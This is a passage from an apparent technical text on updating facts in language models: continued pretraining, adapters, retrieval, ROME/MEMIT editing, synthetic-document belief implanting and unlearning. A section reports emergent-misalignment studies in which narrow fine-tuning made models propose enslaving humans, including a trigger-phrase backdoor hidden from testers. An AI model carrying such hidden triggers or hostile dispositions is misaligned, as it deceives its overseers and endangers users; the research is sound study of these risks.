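For V3.1, DeepSeek trained the V3 base model further to make it better at handling long documents. This continued pretraining, which is next-token prediction starting from existing weights, used 630 billion tokens of text in stretches of about 32,000 tokens, then 209 billion in stretches of about 128,000.

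The 839 billion tokens are about 6 per cent of the original 14.8 trillion, but that share understates the compute required, because attention needs more computation per token on longer texts. V3's long-text stage took 119,000 GPU-hours for about 126 billion tokens, roughly five times as many hours per token as pretraining. At the same speeds, V3.1's extra training would have taken between 470,000 and 790,000 GPU-hours, or 18 to 30 per cent of V3's pretraining. The range is wide because the published hours for V3 combine the two text lengths.

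For V3.2, DeepSeek changed the model's design without discarding its weights. In V3.1, attention compares each token with every earlier one, which gets slow in long texts. DeepSeek added a small component that scores the earlier tokens, so that attention uses only the 2,048 most relevant. It first trained only this component, on 2.1 billion tokens, with the old weights frozen. Then it trained all the weights together on another 944 billion tokens so that the old ones could adapt. An experimental version of V3.2 performed about as well as its predecessor on short and long texts, and was much cheaper to run on long ones. DeepSeek then repeated the post-training.

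DeepSeek trained V4 from scratch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, neither of which has the same shape as V3. Training began with short texts and a step size that gradually increased, as one would expect with new weights. By the six-operations rule, pretraining the larger model took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as for V3.

The new design was meant partly to handle texts of a million tokens efficiently, and probably also to improve the model's knowledge. DeepSeek had acknowledged that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models, blamed this on too little training compute, and planned to fix it with more pretraining. This seems to have worked for the larger new model, V4-Pro, which scored 55.2 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, compared with 28.3 per cent for the V3.2 base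 model. The smaller V4-Flash scored only 30.1 per cent despite training on nearly as much text as V4-Pro, so more text alone was not enough. V4-Pro's greater size probably accounts for most of its lead.

DeepSeek also started over for V4.1-Flash, which it announced in September (DeepSeek, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) states that DeepSeek trained the model "from scratch", with a new architecture and with images included from the beginning. The training text also included more recent computer code, and DeepSeek filtered out low-quality machine translations and the output of weaker models. Continued pretraining could not have done this filtering, because it cannot remove text that a model has already been trained on. V4.1-Flash immediately replaced the smaller V4 model, and DeepSeek began to route requests for V4-Pro to it while a larger V4.1 model was still to come.

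DeepSeek's reports give new designs, larger sizes and better data as reasons for retraining from scratch. None of the reports mentions a factual error that only retraining could fix.

Outsiders can also train a model further without having paid for its original training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a team led by the Chinese technology company Huawei further trained all of V4-Pro's weights on a cluster of 1,000 Huawei chips.

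### Keeping a model up to date

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date after which its training data contain little or no text. The weights cannot reflect an election held after that date. The date a developer announces can be misleading, because a collection of web pages saved in 2024 includes many written years earlier. Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that what a model has learned about a source often best matches a version from well before the official cut-off.

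Continued pretraining can move the cut-off forward, although DeepSeek used it for other purposes. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether it works as well as starting again by continuing to train models of 405 million and 10 billion weights on a new dataset. They raised the step size again at the start, lowered it gradually, and mixed in some old text as rehearsal. The resulting models matched ones trained from random weights on all the old and new data together, in final error and average scores on standard tests, with a fraction of the computation. This is some of the best evidence that a real update doesn't need full retraining. However, a model might match the retrained one on average and still give last year's answer to a particular question, since the old text that supports that answer was part of its training and may be part of the rehearsal too.

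### Adapters

Even ordinary fine-tuning of a model this large takes a lot of memory and storage. The training program has to hold several extra numbers in memory for every weight it adjusts, and each fine-tuned version is a complete new copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

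The weights between two layers of units form a table, or matrix, W. If it has d rows and k columns, it holds d × k weights. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. Only B and A are trained, and together they hold r × (d + k) numbers. V4-Flash, for example, keeps a list of 4,096 activations for each token. A matrix that turns one such list into another has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. An adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing.

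For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. The arithmetic fell only from six operations per weight to about four, because the program still has to run the whole model forward and pass error signals back through it. It skips only the derivatives for the frozen weights.

The low rank limits what an adapter can do. With r = 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so for an input x the adapter adds

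b × (a · x)

to the output. It can measure how much of one pattern the input contains, and push the output in one direction by that amount. Higher ranks allow more patterns and more directions. Dan Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics in 2024. LoRA generally learned less, but it also did less damage to the model's other abilities. An adapter is also easy to undo, since subtracting BA gives back the original weights exactly. This makes it a poor way to remove something for good, for the same reason that steering is.

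Adapters and full fine-tuning both work better for teaching a model a style or a skill than for teaching it facts. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on question-and-answer pairs, some covering facts it had already learned and others covering new ones. It learned the new facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it began to give more wrong answers to questions about facts it had learned before. One possible explanation is that the new examples taught it to produce answers its earlier training did not support.

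### Looking facts up instead

Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. In a typical system, a program cuts a collection of documents into passages and uses a network to turn each passage into a list of numbers. When somebody asks a question, the program turns it into a list of the same length and calculates the dot product of that list with each passage's list. The program then adds the passages with the highest scores to the model's input along with the question, and the model processes them like any other text.

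Someone can correct a fact by editing the document, which restores much of the convenience of a rule-based system like MYCIN. However, the model has to process extra text with every question, and the correction has no effect if the search misses the right passage.

Oded Ovadia and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning in 2023. They wrote multiple-choice questions about events too recent for the models' training data and took the new facts from Wikipedia articles. Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, answered 48 per cent correctly without help. Continued training on the articles raised its score to 50 per cent. Adding several paraphrases of each passage raised it to 59 per cent, which suggests that a model must be trained on many wordings of a fact before it can use it. Retrieval with the original model reached 88 per cent, and retrieval with the best fine-tuned version reached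 83 per cent.

These models were small by today's standards, but developers of much larger ones also rely on retrieval for recent facts. DeepSeek built V3.1 to call a search tool when a question needs up-to-date information. With search, V3.1 scored 93.4 per cent on SimpleQA, the test from which SimpleQA Verified was made. The tests and set-ups differ, so this score cannot be compared directly with V4-Pro's 55.2 per cent from memory, but the gap is large enough to suggest that looking up a fact is still much more reliable than recalling it.

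### When a document contradicts the weights

Retrieval adds a second source of knowledge but doesn't remove what is already stored in the model's weights. If the two conflict, nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will follow the retrieved passage.

For simple questions, a model usually follows the documents it is given, sometimes too readily. Kevin Wu and colleagues gave leading models of 2024 passages with deliberate errors, and the models replaced their own correct answers with the wrong ones more than 60 per cent of the time. This happened less often when the error was extreme or when the model had given its original answer a high probability. A model that follows its documents closely will therefore pick up mistakes from them, but one that follows them less closely will miss some corrections.

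The task gets harder when the model has to reason with the new fact. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,500 questions on world facts, programming and mathematics. One example asks where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. In September 2025, a model had to know that the prime minister was Keir Starmer to answer correctly, but a model with an older training cut-off might assume it was Rishi Sunak and give his wife's birthplace instead.

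The researchers broke each question into the separate facts it required, about four or five on average. They asked a model about each fact ten times and counted the fact as known if the correct answer was the most common one. Then they gave the model the facts it was missing and asked the full question again. The gains were limited even though the model now had every fact it needed, and in some cases models did worse than with no added facts. Performance also fell as the researchers supplied more facts, including ones that belonged to other questions, as a real search often would.

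Feng and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. Sometimes a model did not use the new facts faithfully in its reasoning, and sometimes it used them but still reasoned badly. Only the first is clearly a conflict between old and new knowledge, so some of the failures would remain even if the weights stored nothing about who the prime minister was. The models were also fairly small, such as versions of Llama and Qwen with at most 11 billion weights and OpenAI's o4-mini, and larger ones may do better. Still, giving a model a correct fact in its prompt is clearly not equivalent to training it on that fact.

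### Narrow training with broad effects

A change made through retrieval may do too little, while fine-tuning can do too much. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers.

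On eight questions selected for the main test, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, the fine-tuned model proposed that AI should enslave humans and suggested dangerous activities to a bored user. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

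In control experiments, a model trained on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the code was identical, the effect apparently depended on the assistant deceiving someone. In another experiment, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when that phrase was present and almost none otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

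A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported misaligned answers at rates of up to about 50 per cent, in a more capable model. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports instead of insecure code, and got misaligned answers to up to 40 per cent of questions. They saw the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. A single rank-1 adapter, which can only push one layer's output in one direction, was enough to affect a model's answers on almost any subject.

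This looks like the earlier example of the gorilla and the onions. The smallest weight change that makes bad medical advice more likely seems to be one that makes bad advice in general more likely. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this idea by penalising any change in the model's answers on other subjects, and could then train a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere. But for a weight change of a given size, the narrow solution fitted the training examples less well than the general one. In the two-weight network, the correction that left the other answer unchanged also needed a longer step.

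Researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause inside the model. They found a feature that was normally active on text by morally dubious characters and became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Steering the model along this feature could produce or suppress misaligned answers. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples returned the model to normal behaviour on their tests. This took far less compute than pretraining again, but someone first had to notice that training on code had changed what the model said about humanity.

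## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome: editing one fact in GPT

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code changed its statements about humanity, so correcting a single fact requires a much narrower method. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one called ROME, short for rank-one model editing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*. In their best-known example, they changed one table of weights in GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the edited model described a train journey to Rome. In another test, it put the tower right across from the Vatican.

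Researchers call this kind of targeted change knowledge editing. A false fact makes a useful test because the model is very unlikely to have learned it from its training text, so if the answer changes to Rome, the edit must be the cause.

### Tracing where the model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a method they called causal tracing. The method runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and saves the list of activations for each token at each layer. A second run adds random noise to the tokens of "Eiffel Tower", which usually makes the model lose the right answer. A third run adds the same noise but restores one of the saved lists. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that list carried information needed for the answer. The third run is repeated for every token and layer.

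They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, already knew. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the normal run and 8.5 per cent in the noisy one. Putting back the most helpful list at the last token of the subject's name raised the average to 19.5 per cent. That figure is slightly inflated because it uses the best layer for each fact separately. With the same layer for every fact, the highest average was 15.0 per cent, at around the 15th layer.

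To find out which part of a layer mattered, Meng and colleagues repeated the test while holding the small networks at their noisy values. Restoring the lower layers then had much less effect, so the information seems to pass through the small networks in the middle layers. They proposed that these networks take in the subject's name and add what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

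GPT's attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so at "Tower" the model cannot use the later words "is located in". What it retrieves there therefore cannot depend on whether the question is about the tower's city, height or designer. An edit at this point affects the model's whole description of the tower, and whoever makes the edit has to make sure that only the city changes.

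### A layer as a memory

The small network in each layer has two tables of weights. The first turns a token's list of activations into hidden-unit activations, and the second, W, turns those into the output. ROME changes only W. It treats the hidden activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" as a key, k, and the output as a value, v, which describes the tower. W acts as a memory because multiplying it by any key gives roughly that key's value.

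Moving the tower means finding new weights W′ for which W′k = v, where v now describes a tower in Rome, while changing the outputs for all other keys as little as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The key k depends slightly on the words before the name, so the program averages it over 50 short random openings. The program finds v by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output (not its weights) until the model completes the prompt with "Rome". A penalty limits changes to what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still identifies it as a tower.

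C summarises the other keys. It is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over a large sample of them, and each entry records how strongly two hidden units tend to be active together. C⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that Λ times the row gives a table of the same shape as W. Λ itself is a list that sets the direction and size of the change:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k) · k)

For any input x, the edit adds Λ × ((C⁻¹k) · x) to the layer's output, as a rank-1 adapter would. If x is the tower's key, k, the added term equals v − Wk, so the output becomes v.

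C limits the edit's effect on other answers, as the second input did in the two-weight network. Building C from that network's two inputs gives C⁻¹k = (1, −0.75) and Λ = −1, so the edit is (−1, 0.75), the step that corrected one answer and left the other unchanged. Replacing C with the identity matrix gives the crude step (−1, 0). Nobody can list every input a language model has learned to handle, so Meng and colleagues estimated C by running Wikipedia text through the model. This limits the average damage across typical inputs, but any particular fact could still be altered.

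### The first results

To test the method, they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with related prompts. An edit counted as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For neighbouring subjects, such as the Louvre, the old answer had to remain more probable. The table gives the percentage of successes for 2,000 edits to GPT-J, each made separately.

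| Method | Original prompt | Other wordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact made the model place most of the neighbours in Rome too. Limiting how much the weights could change protected the neighbours, but the model then often gave the new answer only in the original wording. ROME avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers compared text from the edited models and rated ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

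ROME edits work in one direction only. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse need separate edits. *But is it really in Rome?*, a critique of the method, describes the same problem with the prompt "Rome has a tower called the". The edit also depends on the subject's name, so changing a fact about "cheese" does not change it for the French "fromage". ROME therefore seems to change what the model associates with a name more than what it has learned about the thing.

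### Thousands of facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, the change to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

R contains the differences between the new values and the layer's current outputs. C₀ is the estimate of C multiplied by a number that sets how much weight the old knowledge gets relative to the new. ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT accepts a small error on each fact so that thousands can be stored together. MEMIT also spreads the change over six layers of GPT-J so that no single layer has to change much.

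After 10,000 edits, each inserting a false fact, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 98.9 per cent of the time on the original prompts and 88.6 per cent on other wordings. Its score on neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 per cent on all three measures, the level of chance. Its scores had already started to fall by 32 edits.

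MEMIT also worked for 10,000 true facts. GPT-J answered 26.4 per cent of the questions about them correctly before the edits and 96.7 per cent afterwards, while its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed. Inserting 10,000 false facts took about seven and a half hours on a workstation. These results are some of the strongest early evidence against the view that a real correction needs full retraining.

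### Four tests for an edit

These experiments mostly asked about the new fact and its neighbours. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, use a fuller set of tests that has become common:

| Test | What it measures | Example after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The model gives the new answer to the edited question | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome |
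| Generalisation | It does so in other wordings | To visit the tower, book a flight to Rome |
| Locality | Answers to unrelated questions stay the same | The Louvre is still in Paris |
| Portability | The model can reason from the new fact | The Eiffel Tower is in Italy |

Portability also covers other names for the subject and reversed questions, such as which famous iron tower stands in Rome. It is not always obvious whether a related fact should stay the same (locality) or change with the edit (portability). For example, moving the tower should change the view from the top but not who designed it.

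### Tracing does not show where to edit

ROME edits a middle layer because causal tracing suggests that facts are stored there. Meng and colleagues also tried editing each layer of GPT-2 XL in turn. Edits to the middle layers worked best, which they took as further evidence that the model stores its facts there.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, tested the connection in GPT-J using facts from CounterFact. For each fact, they compared the strength of the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at that layer, and found almost no relationship. The choice of layer was a strong predictor of edit success, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact barely improved the predictions.

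Both findings can be true, because averages over many facts can peak in the same layers even if the results for individual facts do not match. One explanation is that all the layers add to the same list of activations, so a strong enough addition in one layer can override the others, wherever the model originally stored the fact. A successful edit is therefore only weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. This weakens the theory behind ROME more than its usefulness as a tool.

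### Implied facts and repeated edits

Editing one fact often fails to update the facts that follow from it. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues published a set of about 5,000 edits, each with questions about the facts it implies. For example, after an edit that makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also answer that Lily-Rose Depp is Jack's sister. Editing methods often left such answers unchanged. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave better results than any of these methods.

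Other edits change facts they should not, and the damage builds up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily as researchers made up to 2,000 successive edits to GPT-J with either ROME or MEMIT. With ROME, a single edit could also suddenly disable the model. MEMIT was less prone to this and forgot just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did, although it did not always install the new fact. Part of the cause may be that C comes from ordinary Wikipedia text, so it gives no special protection to the false facts from earlier edits.

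Ordinary fine-tuning has a similar problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking facts that share a person, place or thing. They used low-rank adapters to teach four models false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, and asked the models about facts up to five links away. Across about 139,000 checks, roughly 36 per cent of the answers that had been right before the update were wrong afterwards.

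The update did the most damage to facts about widely mentioned things. This was unexpected, because earlier research had found that rare facts were harder to learn and keep. Similarity between names explained little of the damage. Rehearsing a small set of popular facts during the update reduced the damage, so the remedy from the addition network still helps in models with up to 31 billion weights. The Eiffel Tower appears in many facts about Paris and France, so it is probably one of the riskier subjects to edit.

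### Lenient scoring

Some of the early success came from how researchers scored the edits. On CounterFact, an edit passes if the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", such as 2 per cent against 1 per cent, even if the model would write something else.

Many later studies used teacher forcing, in which the scoring program gives the model the correct beginning of the answer before checking the next token. If the answer is "deputy high court judge", the program supplies "deputy high court" and checks whether the model adds "judge", even though the model might have started with a different word on its own. The program also stops at the end of the expected answer, so it doesn't detect when a model writes "Rome" and then contradicts itself.

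In 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues let edited models write their answers freely. On average, 38.5 per cent of single edits succeeded, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. This affects the absolute scores more than comparisons between methods that share a scoring rule. ROME may still be better than fine-tuning at a single edit, but a score of 99 per cent on a lenient test is a poor guide to how often a user would see the new answer.

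### Keeping edits out of the way

Several newer methods try to prevent the side effects. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, restricts a MEMIT-style change to directions that protected facts do not use. It collects the keys from a large sample of text in a table K₀ and finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component. A matrix P then removes everything else from the change Δ. Because PK₀ is close to zero,

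(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

and the outputs for the sampled text stay nearly the same. The sparing step in the two-weight network works for the same reason. AlphaEdit needs the sample to leave some directions free, and it cannot protect inputs that look unlike anything in the sample.

Another group of methods leaves the original weights alone and keeps the edits in added memory. GRACE, for example, stores a list of activations, each with a replacement output, and uses the replacement only when a new input comes close enough to a stored one. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, build the memory into the layer itself:

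output = Wh + Ug(h)

Here h is the layer's input, each column of U holds what one edit adds, and g(h) is a list of gates, one per edit. A gate stays at exactly zero unless the input matches its edit. Training sets each gate using rewordings of the edited fact, which should open it, and questions that should leave it closed, including some about other properties of the same subject.

Li and colleagues made between 839 and 1,301 edits to each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. ALOE gave the new answer to at least 95.5 per cent of the original questions and left at least 98.1 per cent of unrelated answers unchanged. But on reworded questions, it gave the new answer only 22 to 47 per cent of the time. The gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original requests and 0.06 for rewordings. GRACE did worse, giving the new answer to at most 9 per cent of rewordings. These methods avoid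 damage largely because their edits are usually inactive, even in many cases where they should be active.

AlphaEdit had the opposite weakness in the same comparison. After it edited Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered 80 to 90 per cent of reworded questions correctly, but only 33 to 58 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. No method that Li and colleagues tested did well on both measures across all three models.

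### Training on documents that assert the fact

Developers can also change the fact without finding the right place in the model to edit. They have a second language model write tens of thousands of documents, such as travel guides and news reports, that assume the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and then fine-tune the original model on them. The documents present the new fact in many wordings and contexts, as pretraining data would have. This takes far more compute than a ROME edit but still far less than pretraining.

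In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used implanted facts in loosely related tasks, and whether they kept to those facts when someone argued against them or told the model to examine its own answer. They also compared the models' activations for implanted facts with those for true ones. Models trained on synthetic documents often passed these tests, whereas models given the fact in a prompt or through direct edits to their weights did not.

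The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. These were easier to dislodge, and a simple classifier could distinguish the model's activations for them from its activations for true facts. Changing a minor, plausible detail should therefore be easier than changing the location of a famous landmark. Like other fine-tuning, training on documents also risks broad side effects.

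### The 2026 case against editing weights

Ren and colleagues argued at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that the side effects have a common cause. They took a layer's activations for many inputs and found the directions in which those activations vary most and least. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measure of variation was more than 100 million times larger in the most variable direction than in the least variable.

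They then asked how large an edit's effect is compared with the normal signal in each direction. The amplification ratio is

R = √n × |c| / σ

where n is the number of sampled inputs and c is how far the edit moves the activations in that direction. σ, the direction's singular value, measures the total signal over the sample, so σ/√n is its typical size for one input. Suppose the typical signal is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an edit moves the activations by 0.1 in both. The ratio is 0.001 in the first direction, a negligible change, and 10 in the second, where the edit swamps the normal signal. If successive edits push the same way, the ratio grows in proportion to their number.

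A high ratio does not by itself mean that the model will behave badly, because later layers may respond little to a direction that normally carries almost no signal. Ren and colleagues say that weak directions need not be important. Their evidence for a connection is that reliability fell as the ratio rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). For AlphaEdit it was only −0.20, which could easily be chance. But both the ratio and the damage tend to grow with the number of edits, so they would probably correlate even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a hypothesis that others could disprove.

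The experiments are more convincing than the theory. They let the models answer freely, used another language model to judge the answers, and applied edits one after another. On Llama-3.1-8B, most methods that change weights, including ROME, soon scored nearly zero on all four tests. AlphaEdit held up best, with 69.5 per cent on reliability and 55.5 on generalisation, but it scored only 8.4 on locality and 8.6 on portability. SCR, a simple retrieval method, outperformed every method that edited weights.

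The paper gives fuller results for a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason in writing before it answers. These are the scores after a sequence of edits, in per cent:

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
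| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The locality scores make the damage from editing look worse than it was, because the unedited model scored only 15.5. AlphaEdit lowered that score by about half. ROME did broader damage. After 10 edits with ROME, this model's average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests had dropped by only 2.7 percentage points, but after 100 edits accuracy was close to zero. AlphaEdit caused hardly any loss on those tests.

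The comparison favors retrieval in some ways, since most questions concern a single edited fact, which a search can place in the prompt. Even SCR failed more than half of the portability questions, and retrieval slows every answer, while an edit to the weights adds no time once made. Still, someone who only wants up-to-date answers from a model has little reason to accept the side effects of editing. Ren and colleagues allow that weight editing may work under careful constraints.

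In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model once to reason step by step from whatever new facts a search supplies. They can then correct a fact by editing only the searchable store, without retraining the model. With 20,000 to 30,000 edited facts, this method scored 89 per cent on rewordings and 93 per cent on neighbouring subjects.

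### Evidence that edits can carry over

Other research from 2026 is more favorable to ROME. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that the usual portability tests are unnatural. In these tests, a model must immediately complete a sentence such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is". In ordinary use, a person asks a chat model a question, and the model can work through the steps in writing.

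Ye and colleagues edited several models and then asked them multi-step questions in a normal chat format. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 after ROME edits and 60.8 after MEMIT edits, up from 6.4 before editing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.0 and 52.0, up from 3.4. Answers tended to be either fully correct or completely wrong. After ROME edits, Qwen's were fully correct 57 per cent of the time and completely wrong 24 per cent of the time. When Qwen was right, it usually recalled the edited fact first and then used it to reach the answer.

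This finding corrects the claim that edited facts do not spread to their consequences. A capable model seems able to work out many of those consequences itself if it has room to reason. The finding concerns portability and does not address the evidence that many edits cause damage. The contrast with Ren and colleagues' scores may also come partly from differences in the questions and scoring rules.

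Ye and colleagues also found a serious locality problem. When they asked MEMIT-edited models about a different property of the edited subject, like asking who designed the Eiffel Tower, the models gave the edited answer ("Rome" in this example) a higher probability than the correct one in about 73 per cent of cases. When they asked the original question about a different subject, this happened in only about 19 per cent. This fits the order in which the model processes the prompt. The edit acts at the end of the subject's name, before the model has processed the rest of the question, so making the model say "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up satisfies the request as well as changing only the tower's location does.

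The request doesn't specify which of these two rules to install, so small technical choices can determine the result. Ye and colleagues cut the step size in the search for v from 0.5 to 0.01, which reduced the unwanted spread more than a method that other researchers had designed for that purpose. Some of the reported weakness of editing may therefore come from settings that researchers copied from ROME into later methods without checking them.

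C may be another such inheritance. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) examined several edits to one subject, such as the tower's city and its designer. Both edits have nearly the same key, so a single value has to encode both facts, which makes it easier to disrupt. The model started to lose the new answer after random changes of about 93 units for isolated edits, but only about 23 for joint edits. Rephrasing the original statement as a question or instruction moved the output by about 26 units, enough to lose a jointly edited fact.

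According to Liu and colleagues, C⁻¹ magnifies small differences between wordings. Replacing C with the identity matrix cut the movement to about 17 units, back within the limit. They argue that the replacement is safe because the keys of different subjects hardly overlap, with an average similarity of 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. But a low average does not rule out a larger overlap between similar subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, where an edit is most likely to do damage.

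Even a successful edit does not remove the old fact. Anyone who has saved the weight change made by ROME can subtract it, as with an adapter, and the model will again place the tower in Paris. Ren and colleagues also found that edited reasoning models could start with the new answer and then return to the outdated one while writing out their reasoning. This is acceptable for correcting a mistake if the model usually settles on the new answer, but much less acceptable to a person who has asked a company to delete their data.

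## Deleting one person's data: retraining only part of a model

In April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The group did not name him, but its founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was the public figure. Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company replied that correction was impossible. It could filter answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all other information about him too.

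The complaint has moved slowly. The Austrian data protection authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024, and in September it decided that it could not judge the case alone. By January 2025, a complaints unit at the Data Protection Commission in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European office, had taken the case on, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still showed the complaint as pending in the autumn of 2026, about two years and five months after filing.

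Nobody outside OpenAI knows where the wrong date came from. ChatGPT may have learned it from a web page with a mistake in it, or it may have guessed. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a statement a model invents does not reproduce incorrect training data. If ChatGPT guessed, there is no faulty record to delete, and a model trained without any documents about Schrems might still guess a date for him.

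### Blocking an answer

The filter that OpenAI offered is a separate program that blocks questions or answers matching a rule, without changing the model's weights. An operator can install or remove such a filter quickly. If people can use the model only through the company's website, a filter may be all that a person wants.

Filters on names are crude, though. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also would not write "Brian Hood", the name of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison for bribery. This blocked answers about other people called Brian Hood too. A narrower filter could look for dates of birth near a particular name, but a user could get around it by asking for the person's star sign or their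 age in 2011.

OpenAI's claim that it could not correct the date was probably too strong, since a search tool or an edit to the weights could have supplied the right one. Neither could guarantee that the model would never give the old date again.

A second complaint from noyb concerns a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely told that he had murdered two of his children. The false statements then seem to have stopped, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT’s defamatory AI hallucinations* describes his and noyb's concern that the model may have retained them. In this complaint, noyb asks the regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model as well as delete the output. The Irish commission now has this complaint too.

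### What exact unlearning requires

Let D be the training data, D_f the records to forget, A the training procedure and U the procedure that removes the records from a trained model. The removal is exact unlearning if, for every set M of possible models,

P( U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ M ) = P( A(D \ D_f) ∈ M )

where D \ D_f means the training data without the forgotten records. The definition compares probabilities because training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. The unlearned model does not have to match any particular retrained model. It only has to be one that retraining could have produced, with the same probability.

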